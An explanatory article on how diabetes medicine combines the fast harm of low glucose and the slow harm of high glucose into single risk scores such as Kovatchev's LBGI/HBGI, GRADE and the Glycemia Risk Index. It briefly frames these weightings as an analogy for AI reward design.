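# How diabetes medicine scores fast and slow harm in one number, and what this teaches about AI reward design

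## Diabetes, its fast harm and its slow harm

Diabetes mellitus is a group of disorders in which the blood carries too much glucose, the sugar that cells burn for energy. Williams, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, put the number of people who live with it above 500 million. Treatment lowers glucose, and insulin, one of the main treatments, can lower it too far. Glucose that is too low can cause a seizure or death within hours, while glucose that is too high does most of its damage over decades, to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels. For some sixty years diabetes specialists have been building single numbers that weigh these harms against each other, and arguing about the weights. People who train AI systems face a similar problem when they must use one scale to score both mistakes that do harm at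 once and mistakes that surface much later.

### What insulin does

Insulin is a hormone that the beta cells of the pancreas release when blood glucose rises, usually after a meal. It lets muscle and fat take glucose out of the blood and makes the liver produce and release less glucose. When blood glucose falls, a healthy pancreas releases less insulin within minutes, and the hormones glucagon and epinephrine (adrenaline) raise glucose again.

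In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells, leaving the body with almost no insulin. About 8.4 million people worldwide have type 1, according to the JAMA review *Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), and they need to take insulin for the rest of their lives. Type 2 diabetes is far more common. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of adequate insulin secretion, often in a body that already responds weakly to insulin. Many people with type 2 manage for years on diet and tablets, but some eventually need insulin too. Both forms occur at every age, though type 1 was once thought of as a children's disease.

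Injected insulin keeps working for hours and cannot be withdrawn, so whoever chooses the dose has to guess at the next meal, the next walk and whether a cold is coming on. Suppose someone's glucose is 220 mg/dL (milligrams per deciliter of blood) at bedtime. A large dose would bring it down but could cause a dangerous low at three in the morning, when no one is awake to notice. A small dose avoids that risk but leaves the glucose high. One night of high glucose does no measurable damage, but thousands of them do. This dilemma arises mainly with insulin and with sulfonylureas and meglitinides, two classes of tablets that make the pancreas release more insulin. Other diabetes drugs rarely cause serious lows.

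### A danger measured in hours and a danger measured in years

Hypoglycemia means glucose below 70 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) divides it into three levels. At level 1, between 69 and 54 mg/dL, a person may shake, sweat, feel hungry and have a racing heart. At level 2, below 54 mg/dL, the brain starts to run short of glucose. Level 3, or severe hypoglycemia, is any episode that alters a person's mental or physical state so much that somebody else must help, whatever the glucose reading. It can lead to seizure, coma or death.

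Low glucose is simple and quick to treat if someone acts in time. A conscious person eats about 15 grams of carbohydrate, checks again after 15 minutes and repeats if the glucose is still low. For a person who cannot swallow, a relative or colleague can give glucagon by injection or nasal spray. Most people then recover fully, but each episode raises the chance of another, because repeated lows dull the warning symptoms and weaken the hormonal defence. In *Identification of Type I Diabetic Patients at Increased Risk for Hypoglycemia*, White, Skor and colleagues gave 22 patients an insulin infusion to test whether their bodies could halt the fall in glucose. Eight of the nine whose bodies could not had severe hypoglycemia when they later went on intensive treatment, compared with one of the other thirteen. The loss is partly reversible, since several weeks without lows can restore the warning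 symptoms in many people.

Chronic hyperglycemia, glucose that stays too high for years, causes harm with far less warning. Cells in the retina, kidneys and nerves take in glucose without needing insulin, so when blood glucose is high they take in too much, which disrupts their metabolism. The resulting small-vessel complications are retinopathy (damage to the retina, which can end in blindness), nephropathy (kidney disease) and neuropathy (nerve disease). The person may feel well for much of the time this damage is developing. Lost retina and kidney tissue do not grow back, and better glucose control afterwards mostly slows further loss. Chronic hyperglycemia also damages large blood vessels, and cardiovascular disease kills more people with diabetes than the small-vessel complications do. Unlike a severe low, which happens at a known time and often in front of someone else, kidney failure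 cannot be traced to any particular high reading.

Too little insulin can also cause fast harm, so the rule that low glucose harms quickly and high glucose slowly has exceptions. Without insulin, the body turns to burning fat, which fills the blood with acids called ketones. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, develops over hours to days and needs emergency care. About half of children with type 1 diabetes already have it at diagnosis. In rich countries, only around 0.2% of hospital admissions for it in type 1 diabetes now end in death, but the rates in poorer countries are much higher. A score based on glucose alone can miss it, because in roughly a tenth of cases glucose is below 200 mg/dL, a level that many people with diabetes reach after a meal.

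### Two ways of measuring glucose

HbA1c is one of the two measurements behind nearly every number in diabetes care. It is a blood test for the share of hemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in red cells, that has glucose attached. Red cells live for about 120 days, so the test reflects average glucose over the past two to three months, with the latest weeks counting most. An HbA1c of 7% corresponds to an average glucose of about 154 mg/dL, but the American Diabetes Association gives a range of 123 to 185, so two people with the same result can have rather different averages. Anemia, transfusions, pregnancy and anything else that changes the turnover of red cells can also distort the result.

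The larger limitation is that HbA1c reflects average glucose and does not show the lows. A person who spends half the day at 50 mg/dL and half at 260 has the same average as a person who stays at 155 all day, but the first person is in serious danger.

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) fills that gap with a sensor under the skin that reports glucose every few minutes, or hundreds of times a day. The wearer can see a low at three in the morning and set an alarm for the next one. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags somewhat behind glucose in the blood. Doctors now get thousands of readings instead of a single percentage, so someone has to summarize them. The most familiar summary is time in range, the percentage of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Williams and colleagues found 36 summary measures in use.

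### The trial that put figures on the trade-off

Doctors argued for decades over whether lowering glucose would prevent the slow harm. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) settled the question for type 1 diabetes, and it also measured the harm that lowering glucose caused. Between 1983 and 1989, 29 clinics in the United States and Canada enrolled 1,441 volunteers aged 13 to 39, of whom 726 had no retinopathy and 715 had a mild form. The clinics randomly assigned them to conventional treatment, with one or two insulin injections a day, or to intensive treatment, with three or more injections a day or a pump, at least four glucose tests a day and monthly visits. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c as close to normal as was safe.

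Follow-up averaged 6.5 years. HbA1c was about 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the conventional group, according to *Blood Glucose Control Studies for Type 1 Diabetes* from NIDDK, the US institute that funded the trial. The trial ended in 1993, a year early, because the benefit was already clear. Among people who began with healthy eyes, intensive treatment cut the risk of retinopathy by 76% (95% confidence interval 62 to 85%), as the DCCT Research Group reported in *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993). Among those who already had mild retinopathy, it slowed progression by 54%. It also reduced clinical nerve disease by 60% and albuminuria, a leak of protein into the urine that marks kidney damage, by 54%.

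The same group reported the harms two years later in *Adverse Events and Their Association With Treatment Regimens* (1995). They counted an episode of hypoglycemia as severe if the patient needed another person's help to recover and the episode was confirmed by either a blood glucose reading below 50 mg/dL or recovery after sugar or glucagon.

| | Intensive | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycemia, episodes per 100 patient-years | 61.2 | 18.7 |
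| Episodes with coma or seizure, per 100 patient-years | 16.3 | 5.4 |
| Patients with ten or more severe episodes | 14.2% | 2.5% |
| Ketoacidosis, episodes per 100 patient-years | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Patients overweight at some point | 41.5% | 26.9% |
| Deaths | 7 | 4 |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, and an independent committee judged low glucose a possible cause of one death in each group. Of the 3,788 severe episodes of low glucose in the trial, 3,684 caused no injury, property damage or traffic violation. The rest included six cases of neurological damage and 17 injuries to other people. One intensively treated patient's low glucose also caused a car crash that killed a passenger who was not part of the trial.

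Ordinary patients of the time might have fared worse than these rates show, because after an early phase the clinics turned away people with a recent history of repeated comas or seizures and gave those they accepted unusually close attention. Since then the fast harm has become much rarer. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of studies in children and adolescents, cites a rate of 7.7 episodes per 100 patient-years at 29 Italian centres in 2011–2012.

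The DCCT Research Group's *The absence of a glycemic threshold for the development of long-term complications* (1996) reported that the risk of complications fell smoothly as HbA1c fell, with no moderate level at which a doctor could stop and escape the trade-off. Equal proportional cuts in HbA1c brought equal proportional cuts in risk, so the risk behaves like c·hᵇ, where h is HbA1c and c and b are constants that differ from one complication to another. These results contradicted a 1995 suggestion by Krolewski and colleagues that the eyes and kidneys would gain little more below a threshold near an HbA1c of 8%, which would have let doctors avoid the range where lows multiply.

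On a curve of that kind, each further cut in HbA1c still lowers the risk, but by a smaller absolute amount. In a made-up example where each 10% cut in HbA1c removes 40% of the risk, a risk of 10 in 100 falls to 6, then 3.6, then about 2.2, so the gains are 4, 2.4 and 1.4. Meanwhile, severe hypoglycemia kept rising as HbA1c fell, although more slowly below 8% than above it. The research group concluded that doctors should aim for normal glucose in as many patients "as is safely possible", which leaves doctors to weigh the lower risk against the added hypoglycemia.

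HbA1c alone is also not enough to weigh the fast harm against the slow harm. *Hypoglycemia in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial* (1997) compared patients after adjusting for their current HbA1c and found that those on intensive treatment still had significantly more severe lows. Two people with the same HbA1c can therefore face quite different risks of severe lows, depending on how they reached it.

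### Why anyone wants one number

Rough arithmetic for 100 people with healthy eyes, treated for six years, shows the trade-off that the DCCT left undecided. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about diabetic retinopathy* reports pooled results from two trials, with most of the patients coming from the DCCT. Retinopathy developed in 23 of 371 people under strict control and 92 of 397 under conventional care, or about 17 fewer cases per 100 people with strict control. In the DCCT's healthy-eyed cohort, the rate of severe lows was 55.0 per 100 patient-years under strict control and 15.2 under conventional care. Over six years, that makes about 240 extra episodes per 100 people, about 65 of them with coma or seizure.

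Whether this trade-off is good depends on how many seizures are as bad as one case of retinopathy, which no trial can measure. It also depends on what counts as a case. According to Wiki Journal Club's *DCCT*, the trial counted a lasting change of three steps on a 25-step scale for grading photographs of the retina. A change of that size usually comes long before any loss of sight. Any index that adds the two harms together contains an exchange rate, the amount of one harm that it treats as equal to a given amount of the other, even if its designers never wrote one down.

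People build such indices anyway, for practical reasons. A researcher may need to judge which of two treatments did better when one led to fewer highs and the other to fewer lows. A clinic with hundreds of patients on sensors needs to decide whom to call first. The need is greatest for an insulin pump that sets its own dose, because every few minutes it must choose among doses that each carry some risk of a high and some risk of a low, and it can't do so without a rule for comparing the doses.

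Some of the vocabulary for such rules comes from control engineering and machine learning. A scalar objective is a single number that a person or an algorithm tries to raise or lower. A reward function is a rule that scores each step a learning algorithm takes, and the algorithm seeks the highest total score. For example, an algorithm learning to control an insulin pump might get a high score for a glucose reading of 110 mg/dL and a low score for a reading of 50. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. HbA1c is a proxy for eyesight and kidney function, and after the DCCT the writers of clinical guidelines set HbA1c targets for patients with type 1 diabetes.

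Discounting means giving later harms and benefits less weight than earlier ones. A 20-year-old who starts intensive insulin treatment faces a higher risk of seizures this year, but the eyesight it protects might not have been at risk until middle age. Anyone who combines both in one score has to choose how much a harm at 45 counts relative to a harm at 20, even if they choose to count them equally.

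## Putting low and high glucose on one risk scale

A home glucose meter covers roughly 20 to 600 mg/dL. Dangerous lows take up 50 mg/dL of that range, from 20 to 70, and highs take up 420, from 180 to 600. The midpoint is 310, which is worryingly high, while the readings a person with diabetes hopes for cluster around 110. Because the scale is so lopsided, ordinary arithmetic on it gives the lows almost no weight.

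Nine glucose readings of 150 mg/dL and one of 40, a level at which many people are confused or worse, average 139. Ten readings of 150 average 150, so the dangerous low makes the average look better. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely readings spread around their average, has a similar fault. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, advises against it because high readings dominate it and because a range calculated from it can extend below zero, which is impossible for glucose. The size of a change in mg/dL is also a poor guide to danger. Patek, Breton and colleagues note that a fall of 40 from 110 carries a significant risk of hypoglycemia, while a rise of 40 causes no major concern.

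### The M-value and Rodbard's index

Schlichtkrull and colleagues proposed the M-value in 1965. It scores each reading by its ratio to an ideal value and then averages the scores:

M = |10 × log₁₀(g / 120)|³

Here g is the glucose reading and 120 mg/dL is the usual ideal value, as in *Effect of Oral Pre-Meal Administration of Betaglucans on Glycaemic Control and Variability*, a study of a dietary fibre in type 1 diabetes. Because of the logarithm, half the ideal scores the same as double the ideal, so 60 and 240 both score 27. The cube makes large departures from the ideal count much more than small ones, so 180 scores 5.5 and 300 scores 63. At equal distances from the ideal, lows score higher than highs, so 80 scores 5.5 and 160 scores 2.0.

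How the M-value weighs low readings against high ones depends on the ideal value the researcher picks. A reading of 60 scores the same as 240 if the ideal is 120, but the same as 167 if the ideal is 100.

David Rodbard's 2009 index of glycemic control has more settings. A reading g between a lower limit L and an upper limit U scores zero, a reading above U scores (g − U)^a / c, and a reading below L scores (L − g)^b / d. The index is the average score over all readings. The *igc* function (2025) in iglu, a software package for CGM data, adds the high and low parts in this way, and users can change the limits.

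With the common settings (L = 80, U = 140, a = 1.1, b = 2, c = d = 30), a reading of 54 scores 26²/30, or 22.5, and a reading of 250 scores 5.9. If the user lowers b, the exponent for lows, from 2 to 1.1, the 54 scores only 1.2, and the 250 scores about five times as high. So the user can reverse the ranking of the two harms by changing one explicit setting.

### Kovatchev's function, step by step

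Boris Kovatchev of the University of Virginia and colleagues published a different solution in 1997, and it is still widely used. Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues (2000), in *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data*, give the full derivation. It starts from a logarithm, on the ground that glucose is a concentration, and adds an exponent α and a shift β:

f(g) = (ln g)^α − β

Two conditions fix α and β. The ends of the meter's scale must be mirror images around zero, so f(600) = −f(20). The ends of the target range that the DCCT used must be mirror images too, so f(180) = −f(70). Each condition gives an expression for β:

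β = [(ln 20)^α + (ln 600)^α] / 2

β = [(ln 70)^α + (ln 180)^α] / 2

Setting the two expressions equal leaves one equation in α. Solving it numerically gives α = 1.084, and therefore β = 5.381.

A plain logarithm (α = 1) nearly works. It gives two pairs of readings the same midpoint when their products are equal. Here the products are 20 × 600 = 12,000 and 70 × 180 = 12,600, and an exponent slightly above 1 makes the midpoints equal.

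A third constant, 1.509, stretches the scale so that its ends fall at plus and minus √10, or about 3.16. Kovatchev and colleagues had two reasons for this choice. In a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, 99.8% of values lie between those ends. Squaring the result and multiplying by 10 also gives a risk score that runs neatly from 0 to 100:

f(g) = 1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]

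r(g) = 10 × f(g)²

The risk r is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL, roughly 7.7 at both 70 and 180, and 100 at both 20 and 600. Kovatchev points out that 112.5 is the point of zero risk for someone with diabetes, not a healthy fasting value, which would be below 100.

The scale treats 70 and 180 as equally bad because they are the edges of a treatment target, and 20 and 600 as equally bad because they are the limits of glucose meters. None of its constants comes from a measurement of harm. Many CGMs report only values from 40 to 400, and using those limits in the same procedure would produce a different curve.

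The function's first purpose was statistical. Many standard tests assume that data follow a bell curve, but raw glucose readings usually have a long tail of highs. The 1997 work covered 13,584 readings from 127 people with type 1 diabetes, and after the transformation 203 of 205 samples were compatible with a bell curve. In the 2000 study, 91 of 96 were, and the transformed readings were closer to a bell curve than the raw ones for 70 of those 96 people. This is good evidence that the transformation makes glucose data more like a bell curve, but it doesn't show how much damage a given reading does.

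The derivation assumes that 70 and 180 carry equal risk. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*, a report of a 2017 meeting, later describes this as something researchers "determined" by using the transformed scale.

### From single readings to an index

The low blood glucose index (LBGI) averages the risk from the low side. Every reading below 112.5 contributes its r, every reading above contributes zero, and the sum is divided by the total number of readings. The high blood glucose index (HBGI) does the same for readings above 112.5. Each reading counts towards only one index, so they can be added, and the total cannot exceed 100.

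The two people in the introduction both averaged 155, but their indices differ. The person who stays at 155 all day has an LBGI of 0 and an HBGI of 3.6, while the person who spends half the day at 50 and half at 260 has an LBGI of about 11 and an HBGI of about 12.

Williams and colleagues list the usual bands for the LBGI: minimal risk up to 1.1, low up to 2.5, moderate up to 5 and high above that. Readings well above the hypoglycemia line also raise the index. Someone who spent the whole day at 80 mg/dL would have an LBGI of 4.0, in the moderate band, without having any lows. That is defensible for a person on insulin, who at 80 has little room for a dose that is too strong, but it means the LBGI measures closeness to danger as well as actual lows.

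*Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* explains that a high LBGI can mean many mild lows, a few serious ones or some of both. An LBGI of 2.25 over a month, for example, could come from a tenth of readings at 50 or from 56% of readings at 80, with all the others above 112.5. Only the person with readings of 50 needs help urgently.

Kovatchev's group also built the average daily risk range (ADRR) to measure how far glucose swings. It adds each day's highest low-glucose risk to that day's highest high-glucose risk, then averages the daily totals. A day with a lowest reading of 54 and a highest of 250 scores 18.5 + 22.4 = 40.9. Kovatchev divides scores into four bands, from low risk (below 20) to high risk (above 40), and reports that the risk of hypoglycemia rose more than sixfold from the lowest band to the highest. *Glucose dysregulation and glycemic phenotyping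 in chronic migraine* (2026) applied the ADRR outside diabetes research.

However, a day with no lows, in which glucose peaks at 330 and never drops below 112.5, also scores about 41. Williams and colleagues reported that the ADRR tracked highs far more closely than lows in young children.

### How well the indices predict

The 2000 study tested the LBGI on 96 adults who had lived with type 1 diabetes for 16 years on average. Kovatchev and colleagues deliberately recruited people with repeated severe lows, so 43 had had at least two severe episodes in the past year and 53 had had none. Over a month, each person's meter stored about 135 readings. For the next six months, the participants recorded any severe episodes in diaries.

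The people with and without a history of severe lows did not differ in HbA1c, average glucose or the standard deviation of their readings, but LBGI averaged 5.2 in those with a history and 2.0 in those without. A model that combined the LBGI with two measures of how fast the low-side risk rose and fell sorted 77% of people correctly into the two groups.

That is a moderate success. Putting everyone in the "no history" group would have been right for 55% of them, and the researchers tested the model on the same people they had fitted it to. They had also left out people with exactly one episode, who would have been the hardest to classify.

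The LBGI, the two rate measures and a person's history of severe lows together explained 46% of the variation between people in how many severe episodes they had over the next six months. An earlier model with only the LBGI and the history had explained 40%. According to Kovatchev, known variables, including HbA1c, could predict only about 8% of severe episodes in the DCCT. The gap is probably partly because the DCCT came to exclude people with a recent history of repeated comas or seizures, while the 2000 study deliberately recruited people with frequent severe lows.

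The researchers also grouped the 96 people by both indices. Each cell shows the average number of severe episodes per person in the following six months, the average HbA1c and the number of people.

| | HBGI below 4.5 | HBGI 4.5 to 9 | HBGI above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBGI below 2.5 | 0 episodes, 8.3% (7 people) | 0.1 episodes, 8.9% (9) | 0.7 episodes, 9.9% (20) |
| LBGI 2.5 to 5 | 0 episodes, 7.3% (6) | 2.2 episodes, 8.6% (20) | 3.6 episodes, 9.5% (12) |
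| LBGI above 5 | 4.3 episodes, 7.0% (17) | 5.7 episodes, 8.0% (3) | 12.0 episodes, 7.6% (2) |

The 17 people in the bottom left cell had an average HbA1c of 7.0%, about the same as the DCCT's intensive group, but they averaged more than four severe episodes each in half a year. A clinic that looked only at HbA1c would have counted them among its best-controlled patients.

In a statistical test across the whole table, the LBGI had no significant effect on HbA1c, and the HBGI had no significant effect on future severe episodes. The two indices therefore predict different things, which is a reason to report them separately.

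The HBGI adds little information beyond average glucose. Its correlation with average glucose was 0.98, and its correlation with HbA1c was 0.7, no better than that of average glucose itself. Kovatchev and colleagues take the 0.98 as a sign that low readings "simply vanish" in an average of raw glucose. They see the HBGI's main advantage as sharing a scale with the LBGI, so that the two can be compared and added.

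The validation does not support adding the two indices, though, because no result in the study shows that a point of HBGI is as bad as a point of LBGI. The study shows that a higher LBGI goes with more severe lows and that a higher HBGI goes with a higher HbA1c. Multiplying every HBGI by three would leave both results unchanged, but the sum of the indices would rank patients differently.

Researchers set the cut-offs for these indices using finger-prick readings, so the indices also need care with CGM data. In 28 people with type 1 diabetes who used both methods for up to four weeks, the LBGI from the sensor was clearly lower than the LBGI from the meter, especially among people at low risk. This is probably because people prick their fingers more often when they feel their glucose is low, while a sensor takes readings at fixed intervals. A linear correction made the two LBGI values agree,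 and the HBGI needed no correction. A clinic that applies the finger-prick cut-offs to uncorrected sensor data will class some people as safer than they are.

### The same formula with other constants

Lalo Magni of the University of Pavia and colleagues kept the form of Kovatchev's function in 2007 and changed its constants:

r(g) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

This version gives a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and zero near 139 mg/dL. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it to train an insulin controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. They consider its heavier weight on lows sensible because hypoglycemia comes on so quickly. They print the outer constant as 3.35506, which gives 22.3 at 70 and 280 rather than the 25 they state. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* repeats the misprint, which shrinks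 every score by about a tenth but leaves the comparison between any two readings unchanged.

A year later the group used yet another set of constants. In *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*, Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, including Kovatchev, tested an insulin controller on 100 simulated patients and judged it partly by the LBGI and HBGI. Their constants assign equal risk to readings of 90 and 180, and zero risk near 126. The indices kept their names, but the scores are not comparable with the original ones. A steady reading of 90 gives an LBGI of 1.7 with the 1997 constants and 7.6 with the 2008 ones, which would move the same person from the low-risk band to the high-risk band.

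To compare how the formulas weigh lows against highs, we can find the high reading that each formula scores the same as a given low. The figures below are rounded to the nearest 10 mg/dL.

| Formula | As bad as 70 | As bad as 54 | As bad as 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev, 1997 | 180 | 230 | 310 |
| M-value, ideal 120 | 210 | 270 | 360 |
| Magni, 2008 constants | 240 | 330 | 500 |
| Magni, 2007 | 280 | 370 | 510 |
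| Rodbard, common settings | 210 | 510 | 960 |

One formula gives a glucose reading of 54 mg/dL the same risk score as 230, while another gives it the same score as 510. Many people with diabetes reach 230 after a large meal, but 510 is a reason to go to hospital.

The formulas can also give opposite rankings of the same two readings. Kovatchev's function gives 18.5 for a reading of 54 and 22.4 for a reading of 250, so the high counts as worse. Magni's 2007 function gives 48.0 and 17.6, so the low counts as nearly three times worse. Most doctors would deal with the 54 first, which favours Magni's weights for deciding what to do in the next hour. But neither set of constants was fitted to outcomes, and other researchers have instead fitted weights to clinicians' rankings of glucose records.

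The weights on single readings affect the total less than one might expect, because highs are much more common than lows. Suppose a person spends 1% of the time at 54, 30% at 250 and the rest near zero risk. The lows contribute 0.2 and the highs 6.7 with Kovatchev's function, compared with 0.5 and 5.3 with Magni's. Even with Magni's function, which is designed to be strict about lows, someone trying to lower the total would gain far more by reducing the highs.

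### What an average of single readings leaves out

The LBGI and HBGI score each reading on its own and then average the scores. Shuffling a month of readings into random order would therefore leave both indices unchanged, even though the patient's glucose would have followed a very different course.

The LBGI doesn't show how long each low lasted. A CGM that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. An hour at 50 mg/dL makes up 12 of them and adds 12 × 22.5 / 288, or 0.94, to the day's LBGI. If glucose stays above 112.5 mg/dL for the rest of the day, the day falls in the minimal-risk band. Twelve separate five-minute dips to 50 would add the same 0.94, although a brief dip often ends before it does harm and a long one can end in a seizure. Averaging over a longer period dilutes a low further, so a single three-hour stretch at 50 adds only 0.4 to a week's LBGI.

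The score also leaves out direction, so a reading of 80 scores 4.0 whether glucose is climbing after breakfast or falling quickly with a large dose of insulin still acting. Kovatchev and colleagues tried to recover some of this information with their two rate measures. They drew a smooth curve through each person's transformed readings and calculated the average hourly change in low-side risk while glucose was falling and while it was rising. When glucose fell, the risk rose by 2.5 points an hour in people with past severe episodes and 1.9 in the others. Both measures improved the prediction of future episodes beyond what the LBGI and the person's history gave, which is direct evidence that the order of the readings helps predict danger.

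*Defining a glycemic persistence index (GPI) for continuous glucose monitoring* (Zhang, 2026) proposes another single number that accounts for duration, the largest k such that a person spends at least k minutes of the day at or above k mg/dL. A GPI of 125 means the person spent at least 125 minutes of the day at 125 mg/dL or higher. In a trial of 168 adults with type 1 diabetes, the index was significantly lower in those whose pumps adjusted insulin automatically than in those using a pump and sensor without full automation.

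The index depends on the unit of measurement, although Zhang presents it as free of parameters. In mmol/L, the unit that most countries outside the United States use, the same person would get a completely different score. The calculation also ranks the day's readings from highest to lowest, so one long high scores the same as several short ones with the same total time. The index covers only high glucose.

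The most serious thing the index leaves out is how one low affects the danger of the next. Repeated lows dull the warning symptoms, in what Kovatchev calls a "vicious cycle", so the fifth reading of 54 in a week can be much more dangerous than the first, yet both score 18.5. A few weeks without lows can bring the symptoms back, but the index only gives those weeks low scores and doesn't count the recovery.

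The indices calculate risk, r(g), from the current reading alone, but the real risk also depends on the person's defences, which past glucose levels have shaped. A formula could allow for this by counting recent lows and giving each new low more weight as the count rises, but someone would have to choose how fast the weight grows and fades. The 2000 study used a cruder method. Its best model took the number of severe episodes in the previous year as a separate input, because a month of readings did not contain that information.

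## Taking the weights from clinicians' judgement

Kovatchev weighted low against high glucose by assumption, treating 70 mg/dL as equally risky as 180, and 20 as equally risky as 600. Other researchers asked people who treat diabetes how bad various glucose levels are and fitted a formula to the answers. This method is appealing because clinicians have seen both seizures and failing kidneys. But it also builds their shared habits into the formula, and two groups of clinicians who answer different questions can produce very different weights.

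### Fifty professionals and forty glucose values

The Glycaemic Risk Assessment Diabetes Equation (GRADE) appeared in 2007. Fifty diabetes professionals gave risk values to a range of 40 glucose concentrations, and the developers summarised the answers in a single curve. *Four-Point Preprandial Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose for the Assessment of Glycemic Control*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, gives the formula for glucose in mmol/L. With g in mg/dL it becomes:

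GRADE(g) = 425 × [log₁₀(log₁₀(g / 18)) + 0.16]²

Like Kovatchev's logarithm and exponent, the double logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and squeezes the high end. The score is zero near 90 mg/dL. It rises to 2 at 70, 11 at 54 and 38 at 40 as glucose falls, and to 11 at 180 and 20 at 250 as glucose rises.

The curve gives 54 the same score as 180, a level many people with diabetes pass after breakfast. It is very unlikely that the 50 professionals would have responded to patients at those two levels with equal urgency. The wording of the task may explain the equal scores. It gave glucose values without durations, so a respondent may have pictured 180 as somebody's usual level, with years of damage to come, and 54 as a dip that a glass of juice would fix.

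A patient's GRADE score is the average of the scores for all their readings. The developers also report how much of it comes from low, normal and high readings. Their example type 1 CGM profile scored 8.1, with 20% from lows and 72% from highs. A type 2 profile from home meter readings scored 10.0, with 2% from lows and 91% from highs. People without diabetes scored 1.1.

### Ranking two weeks at a time

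Clinicians rarely judge a single reading out of context. In *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked them to judge whole 14-day CGM tracings from 225 adults on insulin who had taken part in four trials. The sample had 56 people with type 1 diabetes on pumps that adjusted insulin automatically, 56 with type 1 on ordinary pumps, 56 with type 1 on injections, and 57 with type 2 on injections.

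The judges were 330 clinicians from six continents who said they read at least 20 tracings a month. Nobody can put 225 tracings in order, so each clinician ranked blocks of five from best to worst, for a total of 15 tracings according to Healio's *Glycemia Risk Index provides new tool for assessing glycemic control* (2022). Each tracing received 22 rankings on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers averaged these, sorted the tracings by average and gave each one a percentile, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst.

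The clinicians saw the tracings and got no further instructions. Each had to decide alone whether "quality" meant the patient's chance of a seizure this month, the condition of the patient's eyes in twenty years, or how soon the clinic should phone. The final weights combine their answers.

Klonoff and colleagues' description of the design is inconsistent. They say that every pair of tracings appears together in two blocks, but each tracing appears in only 22 blocks of five. That gives it 88 places alongside other tracings, enough to meet 44 of them twice, and there were 224 others. The numbers would fit five sets of 45 tracings. If the researchers did split them that way, a mediocre tracing in a set of bad ones would have ranked too high. Random allocation to the sets would keep that error small.

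### From rankings to a formula

Reports on CGM data usually show seven measures: the percentage of time in each of five glucose bands, the average glucose, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Klonoff and colleagues first ran a principal component analysis, which finds measures that rise and fall together, and the seven fell into two groups. One group contained time below 54, time from 54 to 69, and the coefficient of variation. The other contained time in range, time in the two high bands, and average glucose.

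In these tracings the correlation between time in range and time below 70 was 0.01, so a clinician could infer practically nothing about a person's time below 70 from their time in range.

The researchers then cut the seven measures to four. The five band percentages always add up to 100, so a regression cannot use all five. They dropped time in range because it nearly mirrored time above 250. They also dropped average glucose, which added little, and the coefficient of variation, which overlapped heavily with the remaining measures.

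A linear regression on the four remaining percentages looked for the weights that brought the formula closest to the clinicians' percentiles. It gave time at 54 to 69 about 0.8 of the weight of time below 54, and time at 181 to 250 half the weight of time above 250. With those ratios the researchers built one component for lows and one for highs. A second regression weighted the two components at 3.0 and 1.6:

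Hypoglycemia component = (% below 54) + 0.8 × (% at 54 to 69)

Hyperglycemia component = (% above 250) + 0.5 × (% at 181 to 250)

GRI = 3.0 × hypoglycemia component + 1.6 × hyperglycemia component

Multiplied out, the four weights are 3.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. If the total exceeds 100, the GRI is 100.

Two people can both spend 70% of their time in range and get different scores. If the first spends the other 30% between 181 and 250, the score is 0.8 × 30 = 24. If the second spends 20% between 181 and 250, 6% between 54 and 69, and 4% below 54, the score is 16 + 14.4 + 12 = 42.4. The clinicians' rankings of tracings with about 70% in range also varied, from the 25th to the 62nd percentile.

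One hour below 54 raises the GRI as much as 3 hours 45 minutes between 181 and 250, or a little under two hours above 250. Every reading within a band counts the same, so 53 and 35 have equal weight, although 35 is far more dangerous. A low at 3 a.m. also counts the same as one at noon.

GRADE, the GRI and the risk functions of Kovatchev and Magni all average over time, so their exchange rates can be compared. The table shows how many minutes at a high level each formula treats as equal to one minute at 50 mg/dL.

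| Formula | Minutes at 215 | Minutes at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Kovatchev, 1997 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| GRI | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| Magni, 2007 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

GRADE and the GRI both come from clinicians' opinions, yet they differ almost fourfold in how heavily they weigh moderate highs against lows. GRADE scores a minute at 300 as worse than a minute at 50, while the GRI scores it as about half as bad. The GRI's panel worked fifteen years later, and its clinicians had seen thousands of night-time lows that finger-prick testing misses. The difference in task probably matters more. GRADE's respondents scored isolated glucose readings, while the GRI's compared whole fortnights in which a few low hours stood out against many high ones. Either way, surveys of clinicians don't all measure the same fixed set of weights.

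### How good is the fit?

The GRI correlates with the clinicians' percentiles at r = 0.95, with a typical error of about 9 percentile points. The typical error is about 12 points for time in range alone and 9.6 for a formula that combines time in range with time below 70. Most of the improvement therefore comes from counting the lows at all, and the finer weighting of four bands adds little. This matters when choosing between the GRI and its simplest alternative, which is to report time in range and time below range side by side.

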